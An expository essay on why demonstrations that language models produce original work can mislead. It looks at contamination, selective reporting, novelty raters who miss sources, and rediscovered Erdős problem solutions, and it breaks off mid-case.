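# Validity problems in demonstrations of language-model originality

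## What a claim of originality says and where it can fail

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In recent years, researchers and companies have presented a growing number of model outputs as original work, including poems, research ideas, hypotheses in biology, and proofs of theorems that no person had proved. Here, a demonstration is a study or announcement that offers such outputs as evidence of originality. Some demonstrations have turned out much weaker than they looked, for reasons that recur across cases.

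Demonstrations of originality draw attention because they contradict the popular view that a language model can only copy or blend what people already accept. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) collects slogans for this view, including "stochastic parrots" and "average of the internet", and points out that several began as narrower arguments. Publishers have written the view into their rules. Lin quotes guidance from SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science that such models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Although mathematicians have seen many of the strongest AI results, *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) mentions colleagues who think that AI "can never become that creative".

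The most explicit academic version comes from David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, whose finding the University of South Australia (2025) announced as a "built-in mathematical ceiling" on what these models can create. PsyPost's *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity* outlines the derivation. Cropley scores creativity as novelty multiplied by effectiveness, and he assumes that a language model trades one for the other, because more probable words make a text more effective but less novel. If effectiveness is e and novelty is exactly 1 − e, the product e(1 − e) peaks at 0.25 when e = ½, and this is Cropley's ceiling. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the assumed trade-off, and whether that trade-off holds is the question in dispute. A correct proof of an open problem, for example, would score high on both novelty and effectiveness.

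The slogans are partly right about how developers make these models. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over a very large body of text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Developers then tune the same weights on example answers and on human ratings of answers. After that, ordinary use does not change the weights. The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data. A theorem first proved after the cutoff cannot have got into the weights, but it can still reach the model through a web search or the user's prompt.

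A model can still give answers other than the average one. Lin stresses that it learns a whole distribution of continuations, including rare ones, and that the blandness of the sample a user sees depends on the prompt and the settings. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) tested the effect of the prompt on fifteen models and twelve topics, using another model to sort the responses by their core idea. Among responses that fell under some recurring idea, the most common one had a share of 0.48 with the plain prompt and 0.34 when the prompt set up a poet's persona. The tendency towards sameness was strong, but changing the wording of the prompt weakened it.

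"Can only" also means more than a tendency. The word "only" covers every output of every language model, so one sound output that is not a restatement refutes the view, even if the same model wrote ten thousand platitudes beforehand. That output does not show how often models produce original work, since one original proof is compatible with a success rate of one in two or one in a million.

### New to whom, and good for what

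Whether an output counts as original depends on whom it has to be new to. Most of the literature uses a distinction drawn by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, she calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before, and historically creative if, "so far as we know", nobody has had it before. *Computer models of creativity* defines a historical novelty more strictly, as something that is new to its producer and has also never occurred in history. Plainer labels for the two are "new to the producer" and "new to history".

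Suppose a model produces a lemma that appeared in an obscure journal decades ago. If the lemma was absent from its training data and its input, the result is new to the model but not to history. It is new in neither sense if the model reproduced it from its training data. An independent rediscovery counts against the idea that models merely recycle their sources, but an outsider can rarely establish that it was independent, so a result that is new to history is a much clearer counterexample.

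*CreativeBench* (2026), a test of machine creativity, measures only what is new to the model, on the ground that novelty in history is too ambiguous to evaluate. *Creative Priming* (2026) argues that the distinction between the two kinds of novelty is collapsing anyway, since anything new to a model that has absorbed nearly everything would also be new to humanity. This argument seems too hasty, because training data leave out unpublished work and everything after the cutoff, and the weights keep only a lossy compression of the rest. A result can therefore be new to the model even if someone has already found it.

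Newness alone is easy to achieve, since a random string of letters is almost certainly new to history. The standard definition of creativity, as Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger stated it in 2012, therefore requires both originality and effectiveness. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* describes this definition as relatively consensual but identifies two ambiguities in its wording. Boden adds a third condition, surprise.

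The meaning of effectiveness depends on the product, since a device has to be useful and a proof has to be correct. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) remarks that every mathematician with a public email address knows the steady stream of purported proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open conjecture about prime numbers. Many of those proofs are presumably new, but they are no use to anyone. Poems have no comparable test, and Boden observes that many arguments about creativity are really disagreements about value, so a counterexample is easier to establish in mathematics than in poetry.

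In the loosest sense of "recombine", people only recombine too, since every proof uses earlier lemmas and every sonnet uses existing words. Stretching the word this far also protects the "can only" view, but it doesn't show that models lack originality. Boden counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one form of creativity, alongside exploring a style of thinking and transforming it. Adamczewski and Bloom likewise note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solutions to open problems often synthesize known techniques, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaging. Evidence can test the narrower view that models can only restate accepted material. An output that establishes something nobody had established refutes that view, whatever the ingredients. It would not refute a more ambitious thesis, such as the one in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*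 (2023) that the training methods of the time could not yield transformational creativity.

### Existence, rate and comparison

Tao writes the general claim about AI in mathematics as a template: some tools will, at some expense and with some supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks with some success rate. People who fill in each "some" differently end up arguing about different claims. For originality, it is enough to distinguish three kinds of claim. An existence claim is that a model has produced an original output at least once, a rate claim is that it does so with some frequency, and a comparison claim is that it does so more often or better than people do.

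Adamczewski and Bloom report both an existence finding and a rate. Their benchmark, published by the research institute Epoch AI, consists of 68 conjectures from the collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. Each model got one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, and four other models resolved none. These results are rates for that budget and that list. Further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying set-ups, brought the number of conjectures resolved at least once to five, including a question that Erdős first asked in 1931. The researchers warn that five out of 68 is not a rate, because some conjectures got more attempts than others. The three extra proofs are still as good evidence of existence as the two from the benchmark run.

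A claim that compares a model's originality with people's must also measure the people's originality, and that measurement can fail in all the same ways. PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* covers one such comparison, a meta-analysis that pooled 115 effect sizes from 17 experiments in which judges rated ideas from people and from AI tools without knowing which were which.

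### The stages of a demonstration

Most demonstrations follow the same steps, though not always in this order. Researchers choose a task, the model generates outputs, often a great many, and someone selects a few. Judges, who may be crowd workers, specialists or another model, rate the selected outputs. Someone compares these outputs with prior work, meaning any earlier source, published or not, that already contains the result or its main idea. Someone also checks whether the outputs are correct. Studies often omit steps. For example, a poetry experiment has no theorem to check, and a mathematical announcement may not use a panel of raters.

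| Stage | Problem that enters there | Matching control |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Contamination: the answer or a close variant was in the training data or the input | Tasks with no available answer before the training cutoff, and no access to later sources |
| Selecting outputs | Only the best outputs appear, without the number of attempts | A task list fixed in advance and a report on every attempt |
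| Judging | Raters take the unfamiliar for the new | Specialist judges who look for likely sources |
| Comparing with prior work | Rediscovery: the result already existed | A literature search by specialists, with inquiries about unpublished work |
| Checking correctness | The new result is wrong | An independent check, such as formal verification for a proof or replication for an experiment |

Contamination, which concerns the model's access to an answer, is easy to confuse with rediscovery, which concerns whether the result already exists anywhere. If a model rediscovers a theorem from an unpublished manuscript it never had access to, the result is not historically new, even though there was no contamination. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum of contamination, from reproducing a complete solution in the training data to applying known techniques in a new arrangement, which can be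 legitimate research.

Human help can enter at the generating stage, which has no row in the table. Adamczewski and Bloom list undisclosed guidance by mathematicians among the weaknesses of published demonstrations. If a person supplied the decisive idea in a prompt, the result may be new and correct but still fail as a counterexample, because the model did not originate it. Researchers can disclose such guidance by publishing the prompts.

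Only some of the five problems leave traces in the output. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public log of attempts by models on Erdős problems, lets community reviewers attach labels such as "incorrect", "known" for a reproduced result, "trivial", and "technicality" for an answer that satisfies the literal statement but misses the intended problem. A reviewer with the text and access to the relevant literature can assign all of these. No label covers contamination or selective reporting, and it is hard to see how one could, because both depend on how the output was produced, which the people who ran the model have to disclose.

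### Which problems hurt which claims

A rate claim fails without its denominator, the number of all attempts, including failed and unreported ones. Adamczewski and Bloom call solutions announced without it "a numerator without a denominator". An existence claim can still hold without it. If a company runs a model on thousands of problems and publishes a single proof, that proof is as correct as it would have been on a first attempt.

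A single selected example can show that a model is capable of original work only if the check for originality is reliable. Suppose raters mistakenly pass one unoriginal poem in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 500 unoriginal poems, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Anyone who shows only the best-rated poem will then seem to have shown originality, when rater error alone produced the result. So selection matters a good deal for existence claims about poems and research ideas, but very little for a proof that a computer has verified line by line.

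An error or a rediscovery defeats an existence claim that rests on a single output, but it reduces a rate claim only by the share of outputs affected. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that within days of OpenAI releasing 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, a sign error had invalidated three of them. Those three no longer counted as evidence, while the other 719 still depended on their own checks. Contamination defeats an existence claim if the training data held the whole solution. In a test with many tasks, it inflates the rate by an amount that nobody can calculate without knowing which tasks leaked.

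Comparing models with people raises all five problems and adds another, because people seldom face these controls. Nobody counts a mathematician's abandoned attempts before crediting the theorem, or checks everything a poet has read before crediting the poem. Human failures are also poorly recorded. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports Tao's caution that a problem may have stayed open for fifty years because hardly anyone tried it, so its age does not measure how hard people found it.

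A fair comparison therefore needs a human baseline with the same tasks, the same rule for selecting outputs, the same judges blinded to the source, and the same search for earlier versions. A study that compares the best of 200 model ideas with one idea from each volunteer mostly measures the effect of selection. The opposite mistake is to search the literature for every precursor of a model's idea but accept the volunteers' ideas as new without checking.

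## When judges take the unfamiliar for the new

Outside mathematics, the evidence that a model has had an original idea usually consists of novelty scores. Researchers show outputs to a panel and ask how novel each one is, often on a scale from 1 to 10. A rater compares each output with what they can remember reading, and if nothing similar comes to mind, the output looks new. The score therefore measures how much the output differs from what the rater remembers, whereas a claim that an idea is new to history concerns the whole record, most of which no rater has read.

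A rater can miss an existing source because they never came across it, forgot it, or don't recognise it in different words, and language models paraphrase easily. Each of these raises the novelty score. Raters can also wrongly dismiss an idea because it sounds like something else, but then they can name the supposed source for others to check, which they can't do with a source they missed.

Averaging the scores of more raters reduces the effect of individual quirks, such as one reviewer's leniency, but not the effect of a gap in knowledge that the whole panel shares. If none of ten reviewers has read a certain paper, all ten can mistake an idea from it for a new one.

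### A blind review of research ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the best-known study of this kind, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing $300 each to write one research proposal within ten days. The five best-scored proposals earned a bonus of $1,000. All proposals concerned prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better results, and each fell under one of seven topics, such as bias, factuality or mathematics. For each topic a human writer chose, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, supplied an idea on the same topic. An automatic ranker picked these ideas from a much larger pool, and Si picked a third set of 49 from the same pool by hand.

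To hide who had written each proposal, the researchers had the human writers and the AI agent fill in the same template, then used a language model to rewrite every proposal in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The AI proposals were longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones, which may have made them look more developed.

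Seventy-nine reviewers then wrote 298 reviews, between two and four for each idea. Most of them were PhD students and postdocs, and 72 had already reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 on several criteria and gave a written reason for each score. The averages were:

| Source of the ideas | Reviews | Novelty | Excitement | Feasibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
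| Human researchers | 119 | 4.84 | 4.55 | 6.61 | 4.68 |
| AI, automatic choice | 109 | 5.64 | 5.19 | 6.34 | 4.85 |
| AI, choice by hand | 109 | 5.81 | 5.46 | 6.44 | 5.34 |

(The reviews in the table add up to more than 298 because 17 ideas belonged to both AI sets.)

The novelty gap of 0.80 is a little under half a standard deviation. The median human idea scored 5, which on the review form meant that it differed from existing work but not enough for a new paper. The median AI idea scored 6, which meant that it probably differed enough. The result held when Si and colleagues averaged the scores for each idea first, and when they compared each reviewer's scores for AI ideas with the same reviewer's scores for human ideas. The human ideas may not have been their writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers thought of theirs on the spot. Still, the study is solid evidence that a mid-2024 model's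 ideas looked more novel to researchers in the field than the human ideas did.

It is harder to say how new the ideas were. According to the paper, the reviewers rated their familiarity with the topic at 3.7 out of 5 on average, but the median was 3, which on the form meant having read several papers on the topic without publishing any. So at least half of the reviews came from people who had never published on the topic they were judging. The average review took 32 minutes, which left little time for a literature search after reading a proposal of roughly a thousand words, choosing five scores and writing about 230 words.

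The form encouraged reviewers to search online and told them to count everything that had appeared before July 2024 as existing work. However, only reviewers who gave a low score had to cite similar papers. Eighty of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers as grounds against novelty. Si and colleagues reasonably count this as a sign of careful reviewing, but for the other 218 reviews, nobody can tell whether the reviewer searched and found nothing or didn't search.

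The reviewers also agreed with each other rather little. To measure this, the researchers split the reviewers of each idea into two halves, had one half pick out the top and bottom quarter of all ideas, and checked how often the other half sorted them the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The same measure gave 66.0% for an experiment at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 71.9% for submissions on language models to another conference, ICLR, in 2024. Disagreement of this sort is mostly noise, which makes a difference between two groups harder to detect but doesn't create one, so it isn't a good reason to dismiss the novelty result. A blind spot that the reviewers share is a more serious worry, and it would not show up in a measure of agreement.

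Some reviewers seem to have judged novelty by whether they remembered similar work. A proposal called "Linguistic Pivot Constellation", which prompts a model in several related languages at once, got novelty scores of 9, 8 and 8. The reviewer who gave the 9 explained that the central idea was "one that I have not heard of before". For a proposal about longer prompts for translation, one reviewer knew of no paper with this exact strategy and gave a 5. Another, who had read different work, gave the same proposal a 1, the lowest score on the scale, and linked three papers.

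Si and colleagues conclude from the comments that the human ideas were more grounded in existing research, while the AI ideas were often vague about how to carry them out. The AI ideas may have been newer, or reviewers may have found it easier to recognise earlier work resembling the human ideas, because the human writers had read the same papers and used the same vocabulary. One reviewer noticed, for example, that a human proposal was nearly the same as program-of-thought, a known technique in which a model answers a question by writing code. A vague proposal with an invented name is harder to compare with earlier work. Blind scores cannot separate these two explanations, since both predict higher scores for the AI ideas.

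### Experts who look for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, also used experts but gave them a different task. They told 13 experts to presume that the method in each document came from an earlier source and to look for that source. Language models wrote all 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals that the researchers generated with Si and colleagues' agent, four were example proposals from Si and colleagues' paper, and ten were example papers by the AI Scientist, a 2024 system that writes whole papers on machine learning.

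Each document got a score from 1 to 5, where 1 meant it was completely novel, 4 meant it borrowed a significant part of its method from existing work, and 5 meant its method matched an existing one step by step. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the supposed source's authors whether they agreed, and adjusted the score based on their answers. After this check, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) had a 4 or 5. The number was 18 (36%) when claims that source authors had not confirmed were included. Gupta and Pruthi report that a further 32% overlapped partly with earlier work.

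Si and colleagues had already put their four example proposals through the blind review, so these four went through both procedures. One of them, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", is a method for estimating how unsure a language model should be of its answer. The model solves the same problem several times, then judges how well the solutions in each pair support each other. It uses these judgements to build a "resonance graph", with the solutions as points and the support between them as links. A well-connected graph means low uncertainty.

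In the blind review, three reviewers each gave this proposal a 6 for novelty. All three noticed that it resembled earlier work that measures the consistency between a model's answers. One said they "couldn't find" any prior work with exactly the same idea, and identified the graph as the part they had not seen before.

Gupta and Pruthi trace the method, including its graph, to *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin, Shubhendu Trivedi and Jimeng Sun. Its method also samples several answers, scores the similarity of each pair, and derives the uncertainty from the resulting weighted adjacency matrix. Such a matrix is a table of the strength of the link between each pair of points in a graph, so "resonance graph" is a new name for the same object. Pruthi uses this pair of terms in a later set of slides, *Detecting AI Slop in Research and Beyond*, to illustrate how models disguise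 existing work. The 2023 paper had been online for more than a year at the July 2024 cut-off, so the blind reviewers should have counted it.

The proposal compares whole lines of reasoning, whereas the earlier paper compares answers, and it adds a final step that converts the graph score into a calibrated probability. Those differences might justify a paper, but the reviewer justified the 6 with the graph, which was not new. This reviewer was also about as good as one can expect in a blind study, since they knew the related literature, linked to some of it and reported a search.

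### How far to trust the source search

The source search also has weaknesses, and the paper's reviewers at the ACL, the main conference in natural language processing, raised most of them. An expert told to presume copying will tend to find it. In their published reply, Gupta and Pruthi compare the task to finding bugs in a program, where a programmer who assumes there are bugs will catch more of them and others can then confirm each one objectively. The analogy works for individual finds, because anyone can compare the two methods. It works less well for the rate, because whether a proposal borrows "significantly" is a matter of judgement, unlike whether a program crashes.

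There is some evidence that the experts scored some cases too high. Gupta and Pruthi lowered four scores by two points or more after hearing from the source papers' authors. As one ACL reviewer pointed out, the source authors are not neutral judges either. They knew that someone suspected their work had been copied, and some may have been inclined to agree.

Other features of the study lower the figure. Only one expert rated each of the 36 fresh proposals, so any source that expert missed was not counted. Checking with the source authors removed false accusations, but no second expert reviewed the cleared documents for missed sources.

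Before the main study, the first author had looked at ten of the published examples and found substantial overlap in six. All ten are in the sample of 50, and he is one of the 13 experts. Cases that prompt a hypothesis usually support it more strongly than other cases do. Without these ten, 6 to 12 of the remaining 40 documents are confirmed cases (15% to 30%), depending on how many of the original six were confirmed in the check with source authors. The sample is also small, so sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 14% to 37% around the observed 12 out of 50.

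The 24% also does not apply directly to the blind review. Only four of the 50 documents came from Si and colleagues' paper. The fresh proposals came from the same agent but covered other topics, and the ten AI Scientist papers came from a different system.

The largest gap is the lack of a comparison with people. The experts never searched for the sources of human-written proposals, as Pruthi confirms in the slides. When an ACL reviewer objected, the researchers offered a substitute, using a language model to find complaints of heavy overlap with earlier work in ordinary peer reviews of 990 papers submitted to four conferences in 2016 and 2017. The rate of such complaints ranged from 0.8% at ACL 2017 to 6.3% at ICLR 2017 and was about 3% overall, far below 24%.

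This comparison doesn't settle much, because the experts were told to hunt for sources while the reviewers were doing their normal job. The study's premise is that reviewers doing that job overlook sources. If so, ordinary reviews would show a low rate of borrowing even if human authors borrowed just as much. The documents also differ, since a finished conference submission has usually been through months of reading and revision and a proposal has not.

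The size of the AI ideas' lead depends on a missing number, the share of human ideas that closely resemble earlier work. Suppose that 24% of the AI ideas in the blind review got a 6 but deserved a 3, the score for ideas with very similar predecessors. Correcting their scores would lower the AI average by 0.24 × 3 = 0.72, from 5.64 to 4.92, only 0.08 above the human average of 4.84. But the human scores need the same correction. If 24% of the human ideas were also overrated by 3 points, the lead returns to 0.80. If only 8% were, the human average falls to 4.60 and the lead is 0.32. This calculation is crude because it assumes that the blind reviewers caught none of these overlaps, and some reviewers clearly did catch some. Even so, the available data are consistent with a comfortable lead for the AI ideas, a small one, or almost none.

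In their reply to the ACL reviewers, Gupta and Pruthi mention that two of the 50 documents were judged completely novel. This got little attention, but it may be the most interesting result of the source search for the claim that models can only restate existing ideas. In each case, an expert who had been told to presume copying looked for a source and found none. That is much better evidence of novelty than a high score from a reviewer who may not have searched, although it doesn't show whether the two ideas are any good.

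### Scores without a source check in 2026

Not every later study has adopted the source search. Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, start from Gupta and Pruthi's finding and ask whether more elaborate systems copy less. They compare five workflows, including ones in which a model critiques its own drafts, splits a question into parts, or plays several researchers who argue with each other. Six experts each rated five anonymised proposals, scoring novelty from 0 to 5. Workflows modelled on Google's Co-Scientist and built on Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average novelty score, 4.17, and the one that relies on self-critique had the lowest, 2.17.

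The experts scored "perceived originality". Saraogi and colleagues take these scores as evidence that such workflows "can reduce plagiarism propensity", though they acknowledge that they neither repeated the earlier plagiarism protocol nor checked for similarity with published papers. Experts' impressions of novelty also earned the Semantic Resonance proposal a passing grade, so high scores cannot show that the workflows plagiarize less. A workflow that disguised its sources better would get the same high scores as one that copied less.

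The scores rest on little data in any case. The paper breaks them down by field and reports six ratings per entry, but the entries match the published averages only if one expert rated each of four fields and two experts rated the fifth. The top score in climate research, for instance, would then reflect what one person happened to remember. The abstract also attributes the 4.17 to workflows that decompose a problem, but in the results the main workflow of that type scores 3.83.

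Novelty scores also seem to reflect other qualities. The experts marked down off-topic and incoherent proposals for novelty as well as for feasibility, although an incoherent proposal can be entirely unprecedented. In the same data, novelty correlated with impact at 0.56, and in the blind review of 2024 it correlated with excitement at 0.72. New ideas may well be more exciting on average, but raters who like a proposal may also score it higher on everything.

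### Lay readers and specialists

In studies of literature, the raters are often members of the public, and they err in a different way. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, compared poems by ten well-known English-language poets with poems ChatGPT wrote in the same styles. In the first experiment, 1,634 people tried to tell the two apart and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In the second, with 696 people, readers who did not know the source rated the AI poems higher overall. Most participants seldom read poetry.

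Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems appealed because they were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. On this account, these readers held unfamiliarity against a poem, while reviewers of research ideas seem to reward it, probably because the two groups were asked different questions. Unfamiliarity counts in favour of something when people judge whether it is new, but can count against it when they judge whether it is good or human-made. Neither judgment measures how much a poem differs from earlier ones. ChatGPT wrote each of these poems to imitate a particular poet, and a reader who has never read Emily Dickinson cannot notice that a poem copies her style.

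*The Reader is the Metric* (2025), by Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, examines whether experts would judge differently. They combined five public datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers who ranged from literary critics to students and laypeople, and estimated which of 17 textual features mattered to each reader. The readers fell into a mostly non-expert group, which favoured texts that were readable and rich on the surface, and a mostly expert group, which cared more about how a theme develops, how varied the rhetoric is and how the emotional tone changes. Two panels can therefore disagree about the same stories just because they have different mixes of readers, which may explain some of the contradictory results on AI fiction.

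However, expertise in this sense is mainly a matter of taste, and a critic who values rhetorical variety may not know other stories with the same plot. Judging novelty requires knowing the specific area of the literature where a source is likely to be, which can be quite narrow. The blind reviewers of research ideas were all experts by any ordinary standard, but they still missed a paper on exactly the topic they had chosen to review.

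### A better panel

The first remedy is to choose raters who have read the relevant literature. Gupta and Pruthi gave each expert five proposals and let them pick the three closest to their own work. An ACL reviewer objected that this could bias the selection. The objection holds if the aim is to estimate a rate for all proposals, but letting experts choose helps with finding sources. A larger study could keep that advantage and avoid the bias by assigning every proposal to someone who publishes on its subject.

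Specialists also need to be told to search and given time to do it. The experts in the source search often spent more than an hour on a single document, about twice the average in the blind review. Without presuming plagiarism, a form could ask every rater, whatever score they give, to name the closest earlier work they can find and list how the new idea differs from it. This would correct the imbalance in the 2024 form, which required a source only for a low score. Readers of the study could then check the comparison themselves, which a score alone doesn't allow.

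A fair human baseline has to include this search, so the experts would get human and AI proposals mixed together, with equal time for each. It is hard to hide which proposals the AI wrote. In a test for the ACL reviewers, Gupta and Pruthi found that a simple program could tell AI titles and abstracts from human ones with 98.6% accuracy when the AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People may be worse at this than a program, but an expert who suspects a machine wrote a text may search harder for its source. Rewriting every text in one style, as the 2024 study did, seems to be the best available way to hide authorship.

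One of the ACL reviewers suggested adding proposals already known to be original. Together with deliberate copies, these would show how often the experts wrongly flag an original proposal as copied and how often they miss a real source. Researchers could then use both error rates to correct the raw percentage for each group, which is not possible in either of the two studies.

A search that finds nothing only lowers the probability that a source exists. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of having a close predecessor before anyone searches. If a reviewer who relies mostly on memory would recognise an existing predecessor 20% of the time, their failure to name one lowers that chance only to 44%. If a specialist who would find it 70% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls from 50% to 23%, and if a second specialist with the same success rate searches independently and also finds nothing,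 it falls to about 8%. In practice the second search lowers it less, because two specialists in the same field have largely read the same papers and are likely to miss the same ones, especially if the source is in another discipline.

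## Results that someone had already published

Mathematicians can usually settle whether a proof is correct, so the main risk to a claim of originality in mathematics is often that the proof had already appeared in a paper nobody remembered. The fullest record of how often this happens concerns the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions, in print and in letters to colleagues. A few of the questions became famous, but many appeared once in a long list and drew little attention afterwards.

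In 2023 Thomas Bloom, who later helped to build the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, began collecting Erdős problems on a website. By August 2026 it listed 565 as solved and 652 as open, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. "Open" on this site means that Bloom knows of no solution, though one may exist. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke write that in practice the label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and failed to find it. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 and recommended it to fellow students. He eventually found that it had been solved in a 1976 paper whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", doesn't identify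 the problem.

### The ten problems of October 2025

In October 2025 Sawhney came across problem 339 on Bloom's site, and it looked too approachable to still be open. It concerns a set of whole numbers such that every large enough number is a sum of at most r members of the set. Must the sums of exactly r different members make up a non-vanishing share of all whole numbers? Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page, and on the first query it found a paper with the answer. Erdős and a co-author had posed the question in a 100-page article with roughly 700 citations, so tracing the solution by hand would have taken a very long time.

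In a post on X on 11 October, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search" and joked that it had "solved" a problem "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago", as eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes him. The post made clear that GPT-5 Pro had found an existing solution rather than a new proof.

Sawhney and Sellke, who had recently gone to work for OpenAI, then gave GPT-5 every problem the site labeled "open" and told it to look for a solution online anyway. Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made "significant partial progress" on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, changed the claim when he wrote that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all open for decades. Bubeck now also wrote about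 finding solutions, in a post that 100,000 people viewed.

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references with solutions that he personally had not known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the affair "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post. Bubeck deleted his the next day, saying that people had misunderstood him, and later explained that he had been excited about tools for navigating existing knowledge and had not meant "AIs discovering new results on their own". In *Erdosgate*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes this explanation and doubts that anyone believes it. Bubeck's joke of 11 October shows that he understood what the model had done with problem 339, which, as The Decoder points out, makes his later ambiguous phrasing harder to excuse.

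The paper of November 2025 has the accurate version. GPT-5 located published solutions to problems 223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, 903, 1043 and 1079 and to the second part of 883. It also located partial results on ten more problems, one fewer than the posts had claimed. None of the ten solutions was new to history, and none was even new to the model, since it had read them on the web. (GPT-5 did supply a new idea for a different problem, 848, which Sawhney and Sellke then settled with the help of suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site.)

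The finds were still impressive, and they show how competent people can miss a source. The solution to problem 515, which concerns integrals along a path in the complex plane, follows from a 1984 paper about a wider class of functions. That paper doesn't mention Erdős or his question, and it uses different vocabulary. The solution to problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper. Most of the work behind the comment is in an earlier German article, and even the 1961 paper's review in MathSciNet, the standard database of the mathematical literature, omits the comment.

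### Search, memory and derivation

A model can arrive at a published result by finding it through search, reproducing it from training data, or deriving it independently. Only independent derivation is evidence against the view that language models can do no more than restate accepted material.

The record of a model's run usually shows whether it searched the literature. In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on the Gemini model, on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 correct answers that addressed what Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of these problems already had published solutions, and in five of the eight cases Aletheia itself pointed to the literature. Its answer to problem 333, for example, restated the argument of a 1977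 paper and cited that paper in its last line.

In the other three cases (problems 397, 659 and 1089), Aletheia presented a solution and people later discovered an older one. Feng and colleagues classify these as "independent rediscovery", after checking the logs to make sure that the agent had not taken its solution directly from the older source. That check rules out that the agent found the solution by searching, but not that the model had learned it in training. They acknowledge this and warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution.

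Problem 1089 shows how little the label can mean. Erdős asked whether g(d, n)/dⁿ⁻¹ approaches a limit as d grows, where g(d, n) is the smallest number of points in d-dimensional space that guarantees at least n different distances between them. For example, g(d, 2) = d + 2, because d + 1 points can all be the same distance apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle in the plane, but d + 2 points cannot. The limit exists and equals 1/(n − 1)!.

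Aletheia's proof gives a lower and an upper bound on the number, and both lead to this limit. For the lower bound, it uses all strings of d + 1 zeros and ones with exactly n − 1 ones as points, which have at most n − 1 different distances between them. For the upper bound, it cites a theorem from a 1983 paper by Bannai, Bannai and Stanton. Human experts later found that a remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai had already settled the question, apparently without Bannai and Bannai knowing that Erdős had asked it. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* credits Gemini with finding the remark, but the DeepMind team says people found it. In its log, the agent never opens the 1981 paper, though it mentions the 1983 sequel many times.

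Under their own definition, Feng and colleagues had to count this as an independent rediscovery, but they think the model was very likely reproducing material from its training. Their suspicion is reasonable, since the training data of a model that repeatedly brings up the sequel probably also included the earlier paper or works that quote it, but the evidence is circumstantial. Even if the rediscovery was independent, Aletheia added one short construction to a theorem it openly cited, so the case is weak evidence of originality either way.

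Aletheia found a simple counterexample for problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a proof tool called Aristotle, later found the same one. Someone then noticed that the problem was a variant of one from the 2012 test that selects China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Solutions to olympiad problems circulate widely online, so both models may have had one in their training data. The counterexample may equally be easy to find, as one would expect of a competition problem.

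### A proof that matched Alon's

The most instructive case of probable memory is a "cautionary tale" in Bubeck and colleagues' collection. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a coding theory question that they had been curious about for years. The question can be stated in terms of graphs, which are points with lines between some of them. The problem is to find the smallest number of graphs on the same n points such that every group of two or more points contains an odd number of lines from at least one of the graphs.

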